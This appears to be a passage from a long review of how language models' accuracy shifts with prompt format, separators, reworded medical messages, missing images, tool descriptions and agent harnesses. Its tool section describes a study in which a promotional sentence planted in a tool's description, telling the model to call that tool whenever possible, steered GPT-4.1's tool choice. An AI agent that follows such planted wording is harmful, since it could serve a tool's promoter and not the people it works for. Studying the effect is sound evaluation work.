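This is a strong objection to the largest figures from older studies, though Hua and colleagues did not rescore Sclar's experiments. They used newer models, all tuned to follow instructions, and mostly reworded prompts instead of changing separators. Their results also concern average accuracy, which can stay the same while individual answers change.

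In the researchers' own human check, annotators marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. On 48% of the questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. The researchers had set the models to always choose the most probable next word, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain this.

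Hua and colleagues count these results as evidence of stability, and Gemma-2 was certainly not making a new random guess under each template. A model that guessed among four options would get a question wrong under all twelve templates only about 3% of the time, and would almost never get it right under all twelve. But a company that uses Gemma-2 for hard questions should expect a different template to change many of its answers.

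### Answers that software cannot read

When the purpose is to find out what a model knows, a scoring program that misses a correct answer makes a measurement error. The same miss is a real failure when a company's own software has to read the answers. Suppose a model sorts complaints for software that accepts only the codes B1 to B5, and it correctly replies "This looks like a billing problem." A person or a judge would accept the answer, but the software can't process the complaint.

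*Parseability* is the share of a model's answers that the receiving software can read. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured its effect with four open models, seven question-answering tasks and five wrappers. One wrapper asked for the answer alone, one for JSON (a strict text format that programs use to exchange data), two for labelled fields, and one for some reasoning before the answer. For each model *m*, task *t* and wrapper *f*, Mehta recorded the accuracy *A* and the parseability *P*, counting unreadable answers as wrong. The two indices are:

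Format Sensitivity Index (m, t) = highest A(m, t, f) − lowest A(m, t, f)

Parseability Sensitivity Index (m, t) = highest P(m, t, f) − lowest P(m, t, f)

The first is the same calculation as Sclar's spread, with wrappers in place of separators. Averaged over the seven tasks, the results were:

| Model | Format Sensitivity Index | Parseability Sensitivity Index |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
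| Gemma-2-9B | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.024 | 0.003 |

Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, did worst with the JSON wrapper, an instruction to return a single JSON object without any markdown (formatting symbols used by chat programs). It still began 85.3% of its answers with a code fence, three backticks that make a chat window display text as code. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of the answers and marked 0.7% as correct. The fences probably caused most of the failures, but at least 12% of the answers were unreadable and didn't start with one.

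Mehta found that a fall of ten points in parseability went with a fall of about eight points in accuracy, after adjusting for the model, task and wrapper. Much of this follows from the scoring rule, because:

accuracy = parseability × accuracy among readable answers

Suppose 80% of a model's readable answers are right, whatever the wrapper. If the software can read 95% of its answers in one wrapper and 40% in another, its accuracy is 76% in the first and 32% in the second. The index is then 0.44, even though the wrapper has not affected how well the model answers. Reporting the share of readable answers separately from the accuracy of those answers shows where the problem lies, though the readable answers may come mostly from easier questions.

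The index has several limits. All four models date from 2024, and the most stable one was also by far the largest, so size may explain some of the difference. Mehta capped each answer at 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about a sentence, even in the wrapper that asked for reasoning first, so the cap may have cut some answers off and made them unreadable. Even when the wrapper has no effect, chance produces a gap between the highest and lowest scores. If a model were right 80% of the time in 1,000 independent answers per wrapper, the gap between the best and worst of five wrappers would average about three points. Qwen's index of 0.024 is therefore compatible with no dependence on the wrapper. The gap due to chance also grows with the number of formats, so a spread from 320 formats is not comparable with one from ten.

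A company choosing a model would benefit from comparing a judge's marks with the results from its own software. If the judge accepts 90% of the answers but only 54% are both correct and readable by the software, the company could gain up to 36 percentage points by fixing the format. Stripping the code fences before reading the answer might be enough. The company could also use *constrained decoding*, in which software blocks any next token that would break the required format. Mehta expects this to remove most differences in parseability but did not test it, and it cannot correct wrong answers.

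Unreadable answers do have one advantage over wrong ones, which is that software can detect them and ask again. A wrong answer in perfect JSON passes straight through. (The same applies to AI agents, whose requests to other programs also have to follow a set format.)

### One character between examples

Many prompts include a few solved examples, with a separator between them, to show the model what kind of answer to give. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators, including a new line, a comma and a hash sign, and changed nothing else. In four open models, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, differed by 16 to 29 points between the best and worst separators. The researchers could put any of the model families they compared at the top of the ranking by choosing the separator.

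OpenAI's GPT-4o had an even larger gap of 45.6 points, from 78.6% with an at sign to 33.0% with a question mark. This figure needs more caution because GPT-4o's interface did not provide the probabilities that the researchers used to score the open models. They had to extract its answers from the text instead, and their first program for doing so failed and had to be replaced. Two separators, the question mark and the colon, also account for most of the gap. With the other 28, accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 78.6%. Rescoring the answers with a judge like the one Hua's team used would show whether GPT-4o answered worse after a question mark or only phrased its answers in a way the program missed.

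The open models' results may also depend on the scoring method. Su and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 44% for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, while Hua and colleagues, who used a judge to score the answers, measured 83%. The two teams' prompts also differed, so scoring may not explain the whole gap. But the differences between the teams' tests affected the score far more than the separator, which changed it by only 5.8 points.

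Some evidence suggests that separators affect how a model processes the prompt as well as how it words the answer. When Llama-3.1-8B had to look up an entry in a list of examples, its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The researchers estimated that the model gave the relevant entry 25% more weight with a new line than with a space. New lines were also by far the most common of the separators they counted in a public dataset for training models to follow instructions, so models may have had more training with them.

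Su and colleagues recommend stating in the prompt which character separates the examples. This raised average accuracy on MMLU by 14.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 2.9 points for each of two Llama models. Their results only partly support their claim that this makes the models more robust. The accuracy gap between the best and worst separators narrowed by about a third for Qwen, but it hardly changed for the Llama models, from 18.3 to 17.5 points in the smaller one and from 16.1 to 16.5 in the larger. The extra line is easy to add and worth trying, but a company that adds it still has to test the separator it plans to use.

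### Different questions fail under different phrasings

If one phrasing were simply better than the others, a company could find it once and keep using it. Sadrieh (2026), in the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested whether this is so, using four models from two families. The thesis compares two quantities:

global span = average accuracy of the best phrasing − average accuracy of the worst phrasing

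local span = the gap between the best and worst phrasing for each question, averaged over all questions

interaction share = 1 − global span ÷ local span

Suppose a model answers ten questions under two phrasings. It gets questions 1 to 7 right with phrasing A and questions 4 to 9 right with phrasing B. The accuracies are 70% and 60%, so the global span is 0.1. Switching from B to A gains three correct answers (questions 1, 2 and 3) and loses two (questions 8 and 9). The result changes for five of the ten questions, so the local span is 0.5 and the interaction share is 80%.

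Sadrieh found that, on average, 54% of the variation on individual questions came from particular pairings of phrasing and question. This interaction share rose above 70% on some tasks. Choosing the best phrasing overall would not remove this variation, because gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others in the average score, as with the cancelling errors discussed earlier.

Consistency can also be misleading, because a model that gets a question wrong under every phrasing is perfectly consistent on it. Sadrieh therefore also measured the variation among only the questions that the model got right under at least one phrasing.

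Random variation between runs raises the interaction share too, because it changes individual answers without favouring any phrasing. In Mehta's experiment, 42.3% of the combinations of model, wrapper and question produced more than one answer over five runs of the same prompt. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes *sampling stability* (how much a model's choices vary when the prompt stays the same) from *perturbation stability* (how much its results vary when irrelevant details of the prompt change). An auditor needs sampling stability as a baseline for interpreting perturbation stability.

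A single template is also a poor guide to which questions a model will get wrong. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 easy science questions, using 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of examples. One combination measured each question's difficulty with a reliability of at most 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using all 32 raised the reliability to at least 0.91 in most of the cases checked on three other benchmarks. A company that wants to know which kinds of complaint its model handles badly would do better to test several templates, even if it will use only one.

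### Training on many formats

Developers can also reduce the dependence on format during training. The simplest method is to include several phrasings of each training example. Sadrieh found that this raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation on individual questions, and suggests this is because each phrasing pushes the model's adjustable settings in a slightly different direction. For 57% of the settings, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions. Averaging the pushes, as ordinary training does, lost about a fifth of their strength. Sadrieh instead found the direction with the larger total push for each setting and averaged only the pushes in that direction. When training adjusted all of a model's settings, this nearly halved the variation on individual questions with little loss of accuracy.

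Su and colleagues trained a small Llama model with random separators and reported that this did not help. But the MMLU score of their ordinarily trained comparison model varied by only about one point across the 30 separators. There was almost no dependence on the separator to remove, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the method works.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, studied a bigger change, in the type of question. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each type. A model had to answer at least two of the three wordings correctly to solve a question in that type. The results for GLM4-9B, an open model with nine billion settings, were:

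| Training | Solved as multiple choice | Solved in at least one type | Solved in all four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.7% | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| More multiple choice only | 53.2% | 81.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of questions in all four types, chosen at random | 51.6% | 90.4% | 17.0% |
| All questions in all four types | 52.7% | 92.2% | 19.6% |

The models in the second and third rows were trained on the same number of examples, so the amount of training data doesn't explain the difference between them. Training on multiple choice alone gave the best multiple-choice score but did not change consistency. A company that saw only that score would have picked this model, even though it had not improved elsewhere.

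Even the best-trained version solved all four types for fewer than one question in five. Some of this gap comes from the test. Guessing gets half of the true-or-false questions right, which inflates the figures for "at least one type". Human checkers also found that about 8% of the rewritten questions they reviewed did not preserve the original answer. Open questions are also harder than multiple-choice ones, so a model that fails them may lack the knowledge to answer without seeing the options.

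Size helped more than training in this study. The 32-billion-parameter version of the model solved 26.0% of the questions in all four types without added training, and 31.1% with it. But larger models are not always less sensitive to format. In Su's study, changing the separator affected the MMLU score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model almost as much as the 8-billion-parameter model's. On a set of common-sense questions, it affected the larger model's score more than the smaller one's.

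### Consistency in current models

Most of the models in these studies are small open ones, or commercial ones that their makers have since replaced. Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is more current. It tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four. Each family has one original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

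The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once in a family and the rate of succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

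This shows how often current models make mistakes on easy tasks, but it is weak evidence that they depend on the format. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get four prompts in a row right 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, of the time. The measured 85.8% is not far below that. The variations change the objects in a question as well as the wording, so some may be harder than the original. To isolate the effect of the format, a tester could run one prompt four times, run four reformatted versions once each, and compare how often all four answers are right.

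Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. A company that sends its model only text might therefore see better consistency than 86% on tasks this easy. The improvement may not extend to harder tasks, since Gemma-2's answers to the graduate science questions changed.

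## Medical language models tested with reworded messages and missing images

A company that uses a language model can choose its own separators and output format, but it can't control how patients write. Some type in capitals, and some sound frantic about a mild rash. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such differences change a model's medical advice. It used 61 questions from cancer patients, each with a short medical record that GPT-4 wrote, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where doctors give advice.

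The researchers made nine altered copies of each message. A simple program made five of them by putting the text in capitals, putting it in lower case, replacing full stops with exclamation marks, changing or inserting letters at 3% of positions, or adding spaces and line breaks at 1.5% of positions. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, made the other four by swapping the patient's gender, removing references to gender, making the tone uncertain, or making it "colourful". In one example, the original message describes a patient who has developed a rash. In the uncertain version, the patient "thinks" they have developed one, and the colourful version begins with "Oh god".

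To keep the clinical content the same, the researchers excluded conditions tied to one sex, such as prostate cancer, left the lists of diagnoses and medicines unchanged, and checked the rewritten messages by hand. A single random letter can still change the meaning, as when "I am not bleeding" becomes "I am now bleeding", but such accidents should be rare.

GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model tuned for medicine, each answered every message three times. Llama-3-8B then converted each reply into yes-or-no answers on whether the patient should manage at home, come in, or have a test or referral. Because replies vary from run to run, the researchers subtracted the rate at which these answers changed when they reran the original message. The table gives the remainder for advice on managing at home, in percentage points.

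| Alteration | Answer changed | Changed to "manage at home" | Wrongly changed to "manage at home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Average of all nine | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

The last column relies on clinicians' own answers, which the researchers had for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts.

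The answer changed in either direction 7 to 9 percent of the time, which MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* wrongly describes as an increase in advice to self-manage. Changes towards staying at home rose by about five percentage points. This figure doesn't subtract changes the other way, so the net rise may have been smaller. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, probably because new errors and new correct answers cancelled out.

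The researchers also ran the models with randomness switched off, which should have been a cleaner test. But their table shows 24% of answers changing even for the unaltered messages, when none should have changed, so these results are hard to use.

Accuracy did fall on a separate set of 1,333 exam-style cases, in which the models had to name the diagnosis. Averaged over seven alterations, it fell by 7.5 points when the model read the full case and 7.6 points when it had questioned a simulated patient. On these figures, conversation made little difference, although Gourabathina's team describes it as amplifying the problem.

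The alterations also affected women and men differently. The models' advice on whether to come in changed more often for women under most alterations, and the models wrongly advised more women against a visit. With extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. These differences may not hold for other models. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five newer models after swapping the patients' gender, and most of the gaps were not statistically significant. The exception was MedGemma, Google's medical model, which was less accurate for women on whether to come in.

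### Whether doctors change their advice too

The clinicians in the first study had answered only the original messages, so it was unclear whether rewording would have swayed them too. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four models directly. In that study, 36 medical students judged 800 original and altered cases, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The team concluded that changes of gender and tone affected the models more than the students, while AI-written summaries affected the students more.

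The first half of that conclusion is less certain than it seems. The researchers measured stability with *mutual information*, which is how much the answer to one version of a message helps predict the answer to the other. A model that answers "no" to every message has a mutual information of zero, even though its answers never change. The models in this study almost never advised managing at home, so their low values may partly reflect how little their answers varied.

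*Sense and Sensitivity* offers a better comparison. It used ten physicians, with an average of 12 years of experience, instead of students. Three physicians judged each version of a case, and the researchers treated the majority verdict on the original version as the correct answer. They then kept only the cases in which the majority verdict was the same for both versions, and measured how much accuracy changed.

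| | Accuracy on original messages | Average change after rewording, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |

Comparing Qwen and Llama on ordinary accuracy would show almost no difference, but Qwen's accuracy fell nearly four times as much when the wording changed. The rewording was milder than in 2025, adding at most one or two words, such as "really" or "maybe", to a sentence. MedGemma's stability is not very reassuring, because a model could have scored about 84% by always giving the most common answer.

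The physicians' own row is not a fair test of how consistent they are, because it includes only cases where their majority answer held, which almost guarantees that their accuracy holds too. Without that filter, individual physicians matched the correct answer on tests and referrals 92.1% of the time for original messages and 84.5% for colourful ones. The true effect of tone is probably smaller than this gap, because the two figures come from different mixes of cases and a physician's own vote helped set the correct answer for the originals, but it would still be wrong to assume that doctors ignore tone.

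The direction of the errors also differs between the studies. In 2025 the concern was that rewording led models to advise sick people to stay home. In 2026 most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewording often made this worse. The studies used different models, and the first let them reply freely while the later one asked for a yes or no. An auditor therefore can't assume that rewording shifts advice in only one direction, and needs to count recommendations of both too little and too much care.

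*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) covers four models, none newer than 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and a DeepSeek model. Emotional wording cut GPT-5's score by 39%, from 6.53 to 3.98, the largest fall of the four. On a separate test of recognising urgent problems, all four models changed only about 5% of their answers. Newer models may therefore be steadier on urgency, the most important judgement, while still varying in the rest of what they tell the patient.

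### Which changes ought to alter the answer

A changed answer is a fault only if the new wording carried no clinical information. Tone sometimes carries such information, since a "really" bad headache may be a different problem from a bad one. Gender can matter even when a message mentions no condition tied to one sex. If a 28-year-old has stomach pain, for example, a doctor will want to know whether the patient could be pregnant, but the researchers' keyword filter would keep that message.

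Suppose a patient writes: "I've had a headache since this morning and I've taken two paracetamol tablets. Can I stay at home and rest?" Here are two other versions of the message:

| Version | What a sound model should do |
|---|---|
| "ive had a headache since this morning!! and ive taken two  paracetamol tablets. can i stay at home and rest??" | Give the same advice as for the original |
| "I've had a headache since this morning and I think I've taken two paracetamol tablets, maybe more, I'm not sure. Can I stay at home and rest?" | Ask how many tablets and when, and send the patient for urgent help if an overdose is possible |

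If the advice changes in the first version, the sensitivity is improper, because only the typing is different. A change in the second version is proper, because too much paracetamol can destroy the liver. The second version uses the same kind of hedging that Gourabathina's team added to the rash message, where "I think" changed very little. An auditor therefore has to judge each case and can't rely on a list of approved or forbidden words.

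A model that gave the same reassuring answer to all three messages would get a perfect score on a test that rewards only stability, so the audit needs some changes to the input that should alter the answer and some that should not. It also helps if doctors write down the expected answer for each version before anyone sees the model's answers, because it is easy to think of a clinical excuse afterwards for almost any difference between them.

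*Sense and Sensitivity* based this decision on the physicians' majority verdict, which is reasonable but coarse. As Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge, an unchanged yes or no doesn't prove that two messages are clinically equivalent. For example, physicians could answer "yes, come in" to both versions but mean next week for one and tonight for the other.

### Right answers without the picture

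If a question depends on an image that is missing, the model should always answer that the image is missing. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft study, using picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) and *JAMA*. When they removed the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *NEJM* quiz and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* quiz.

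A written case history can contain enough information to make the diagnosis, so the remaining accuracy is not necessarily a sign of a shortcut. The team therefore selected 175 questions from the first quiz that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many consist of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" and a list of five diseases, so guessing should be right 20% of the time. The table shows the results, along with those of a swap test on 40 questions.

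| Model | 175 questions, with image | Same questions, no image | 40 questions, original image | Same questions, image of another disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 36.7% | 41.7% |

With the image attached, a model can be right because it read the image or because something in the text pointed to the answer, and accuracy is the same either way. Without the image, only the text is left. GPT-5 got 66 of the 175 questions right, when guessing would have given about 35. If it could work out a share *k* of the answers from the text and guessed the rest:

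k + 0.2 × (1 − k) = 0.377, so k = 0.22

Some cue in the text was therefore enough for the models to answer about 39 questions that no doctor could have answered. The questions are public, so the training data may have included them with their answers.

GPT-4o has the lowest score without images because it usually refused to answer, which was the right response but counts as a failure when measuring accuracy. The comparison is a little unfair to the other models, since they were prompted to reply only with one of the options. A clinic's prompt would need to let a model report that something is missing.

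Gu and colleagues then changed the answer options to look for the cue. Shuffling their order lowered GPT-5's score without images from 66 right answers to 56, perhaps because it had learned where the right answer usually appeared. But shuffling also raised its score with images from 116 to 124. The researchers acknowledge that this rise may be due to chance, so the fall of ten may be partly due to chance too.

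When the researchers replaced the wrong options with diseases from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell steadily, from 37.7% with none replaced to 20.0% with all four replaced. The right answer was still on the list, so the model can't have been relying on that disease's name alone. It may have recognised the whole list from training, or picked up on how question writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one. With images, the same replacements raised accuracy to 90.9%, because the new options were easy to rule out.

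In another version, the team replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", which was the sensible choice without an image. GPT-5's score rose to 42.9%. Gu and colleagues report similar gains across the models, though o3's score in their table fell from 37.7% to 34.3%. A model that never picks "Unknown" is choosing among four diseases and would get 25% by guessing, which makes the gains less surprising.

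### What substituting the image showed

The removal test shows that a model can answer without the image, but not that it ignores the image when there is one. To test whether it does, Gu and colleagues replaced the picture in each of 40 questions with a picture of a disease listed among the wrong options, so that the right answer changed while the text stayed the same. This resembles swapping text between chest X-rays, except that here the output should change.

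With the new images, GPT-5 gave the new right answer 51.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the original questions. Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to reliance on learned pairings of images and answers. That probably explains part of it, but 51.7% is well above chance, so the model often did respond to the new image.

The wrong answers also differ in kind. In one case, the original answer was dermatomyositis, a muscle and skin disease, and four of the five models still chose it when shown a picture of porphyria, as they would if they had memorised the answer. In another case, all five models mistook a picture of a brain aneurysm for Paget disease, which was neither the old answer nor the new one, so they had probably misread the picture. The researchers acknowledge that the new pictures, which came from an internet image search, may have been harder. Counting how often a model keeps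 its old answer would separate the two kinds of error.

### Newer models and images that never arrive

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal test on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images.

The share of accuracy that a model keeps without images needs careful interpretation because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of that score by guessing at random. The share also varies between models. By the paper's counts, Gemini 3 Pro kept 47% to 55% of its accuracy on three of the benchmarks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept more than 70% on the same three.

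Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On questions it had not seen, it beat all the leading models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Like a decoding test, this shows that the text contains enough cues to find the answers, but not that any other model uses them. Even so, a high score on this benchmark is no evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

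A buyer might respond by deleting every question that a model can answer without the image. When Asadi and colleagues did this using three models, only 23% to 26% of the questions in each of three benchmarks remained. Luck alone would remove many questions, because if three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the time. The remaining questions are also the ones where the text led every model to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on one reduced set, below chance. The researchers recommend using these scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

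The way the tester removes the image also affects the model's score. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it did worse on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left the image out without comment. An auditor who announces the removal could therefore underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone.

Leaving the image out without telling the model is also closer to what happens when an upload fails. On 200 questions about images that weren't there, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence was added, most models described missing images 90% to 100% of the time. Their written reasoning didn't help to spot these invented descriptions, because it used the same terms for invented findings as for real ones.

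The invented diagnoses also leaned towards serious illness. Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that a medical image was attached when none was, then asked for a diagnosis, repeating this 200 times for each of five kinds of image. Heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common answers. A clinic can prevent the simplest version of this failure by having its software check that an image has arrived before calling the model. It can test for other versions by sending requests without images through the complete system. Testing the complete system matters because the same models detected a missing image more often in their makers' chat products than when the researchers connected to them directly.

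## AI agents that depend on their tools and surrounding software

A failed image upload is a fault in the software around a model, and an AI agent depends on much more of that software. An *agent* is a language model that acts through other programs, called tools. A refund agent at an online shop, for example, starts from a prompt containing the customer's message and a list of tools, such as one that looks up orders and one that sends money. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a definition of the values it needs. The model writes a call to a tool, other software runs it, and the model reads the result before choosing its next call. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. The *harness* is the software that runs the loop and supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory.

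When the agent moves to another shop, any of these can change:

- the names and descriptions of the tools, and which other tools are on the list
- the format of the replies, such as the names of their fields
- the error messages, including whether a failed search returns an error or just an empty result
- the permissions, such as which files the agent can open or alter
- the memory and stored files, such as notes from earlier tasks on how to use a tool

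The harness's prompt can also change, for example by adding or removing a statement that the model is in a simulation, which the next section covers. Updates can cause similar changes even when the agent stays in the same setting. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) lists new versions of the model, its tools, its packaged skills and the protocols that connect them as separate sources of drift.

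### Tool names and descriptions

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the wording of a tool's description affects which tool a model chooses. They used 258 requests, each needing one tool, from a public benchmark of tool use described in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). For each request, they gave the model two copies of the tool that differed only in a sentence added to one copy's description. The sentence presented that copy as the most effective function for the purpose and included an instruction to call it whenever possible.

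The order of the tools affected which one GPT-4.1 used even when their descriptions were the same. It correctly used the first copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, so every request was run in both orders. With the sentence added to one description, GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited copy in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%.

The share of requests that GPT-4.1 handled correctly hardly changed, because either copy worked. The preference would matter more at a shop with one tool that refunds a customer's card and another that issues store credit. An enthusiastic description of the store credit tool could then lead the model to give customers credit instead of a refund.

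Tool names seem to matter less than tool descriptions, at least for some agents. *Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) reports a test of an agent that fixes broken Android apps. The agent succeeded 74.0% of the time with the original tools, 73.5% when generic labels replaced the tool names, and 63.4% when the keywords in the descriptions were masked. The effect of changing names varies by model. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), replacing names with numbered labels lowered the accuracy of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, from 100% to 80%, while another, Qwen 3 4B, stayed at 100%.

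*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) reports much smaller effects when three kinds of change were made separately. The tests used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and 300 requests.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated examples or marketing text in the description | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Parameters renamed or reordered | 76.7% | 76.0% |
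| A similar tool added to the list | 75.7% | 71.0% |

Accuracy before any change varied by a point between runs, so the drops in the top two rows could be noise. This doesn't contradict Faghih's result, because each request originally came with only one tool, so a new description could not lead the model to choose a different one. A shop therefore has more reason to test again after adding a tool similar to an existing one than after only editing a description.

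An agent's accuracy can also depend on the format it must use to call tools. The fourth version of the Berkeley leaderboard includes tests of this sensitivity, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*. In *Natural Language Tools* (2025), tool-calling accuracy was 69.1% when models had to use a structured format such as JSON and 87.5% when they could answer in ordinary language. Constrained decoding, which blocks invalid output, recovers only part of such losses. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), it raised the share of valid calls from Qwen3-8B by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5, because a valid call can still go to the wrong tool.

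When a changed interface leads a model to make invalid calls, software can catch them. On a harsher test with 200 requests, Chattopadhyay and colleagues added a program that checked each call against the tool's definition and returned any errors to the model. This raised accuracy from 58.0% to 80.5%. In a separate comparison, retrying alone raised accuracy by only two points. The program worked well because all 45 failures caused by the changes were invalid or incomplete calls.

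### The same model in different harnesses

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, such as cleaning sales data and reviewing expenses. For nine of the models, the average score was 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in the best harness than in the worst. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose.

Part of the gap arose because Qwen, when run in Goose, kept calling a tool named "read" or "read_file", which Goose does not have. Other models opened files with Goose's general command tool instead. Qwen made these calls on only 33 tasks, out of 261 runs that the researchers inspected, so they can't explain the whole gap. On some other tasks, Qwen reached the right decisions but never produced the files.

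Yao's team ran each combination once, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured how much results vary by chance by rerunning the same model in the same harness. The table shows how many of 45 hard programming tasks three of their seven models solved in each full run.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
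| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |

For HY4-Preview, rerunning the tasks in OpenCode changed the score by as much as most changes of harness did. Across all seven models, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as a rerun. But DeepSeek scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, and that lead held up in both runs. On a larger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently because OpenCode did not continue answers that had reached the length limit. A harness that works well with one model may therefore work badly with another.

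Small tests can mislead a company that is choosing a harness. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time. Detecting a five-point difference 80% of the time would take 445 tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing one setting lowered GPT-4o's score on 15 customer service tasks by 26.7 points. That is a difference of only four tasks, and chance variation between runs was about half as large.

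Other studies differ on how much the harness affects results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites one of the largest gaps, for the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 68% of a set of programming tasks in one harness and 34% in another. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered information, the scores of seven of nine models varied by at most 2.3 points across harnesses, while the best and worst models' average scores were 27.2 points apart. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the range of model effects across many benchmarks was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. The choice of model usually matters more than the choice of harness, but a company that has already chosen its model still needs to test it in its own harness.

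Training can make a model depend on a particular harness. In *Orchard* (2026), models solved 53.5% to 57.9% of tasks in the harness they had trained in and 19.0% to 28.0% in another. *DCAS* (2026) compared four models before and after this kind of training. Every trained model did worse in at least one unfamiliar harness, and the earlier versions varied less across harnesses, so the training had probably created the dependence. *CoTrace* (2026) found that most of the gains from training disappeared in a different harness, though the tasks had also changed.

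The training method also affects how well an agent works in an unfamiliar harness. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a model trained to imitate recorded examples produced valid submissions 17.7% of the time in such a harness. The same base model reached 83.9% when trained with the study's own method, which used synthetic practice tasks.

### When a tool's reply is wrong

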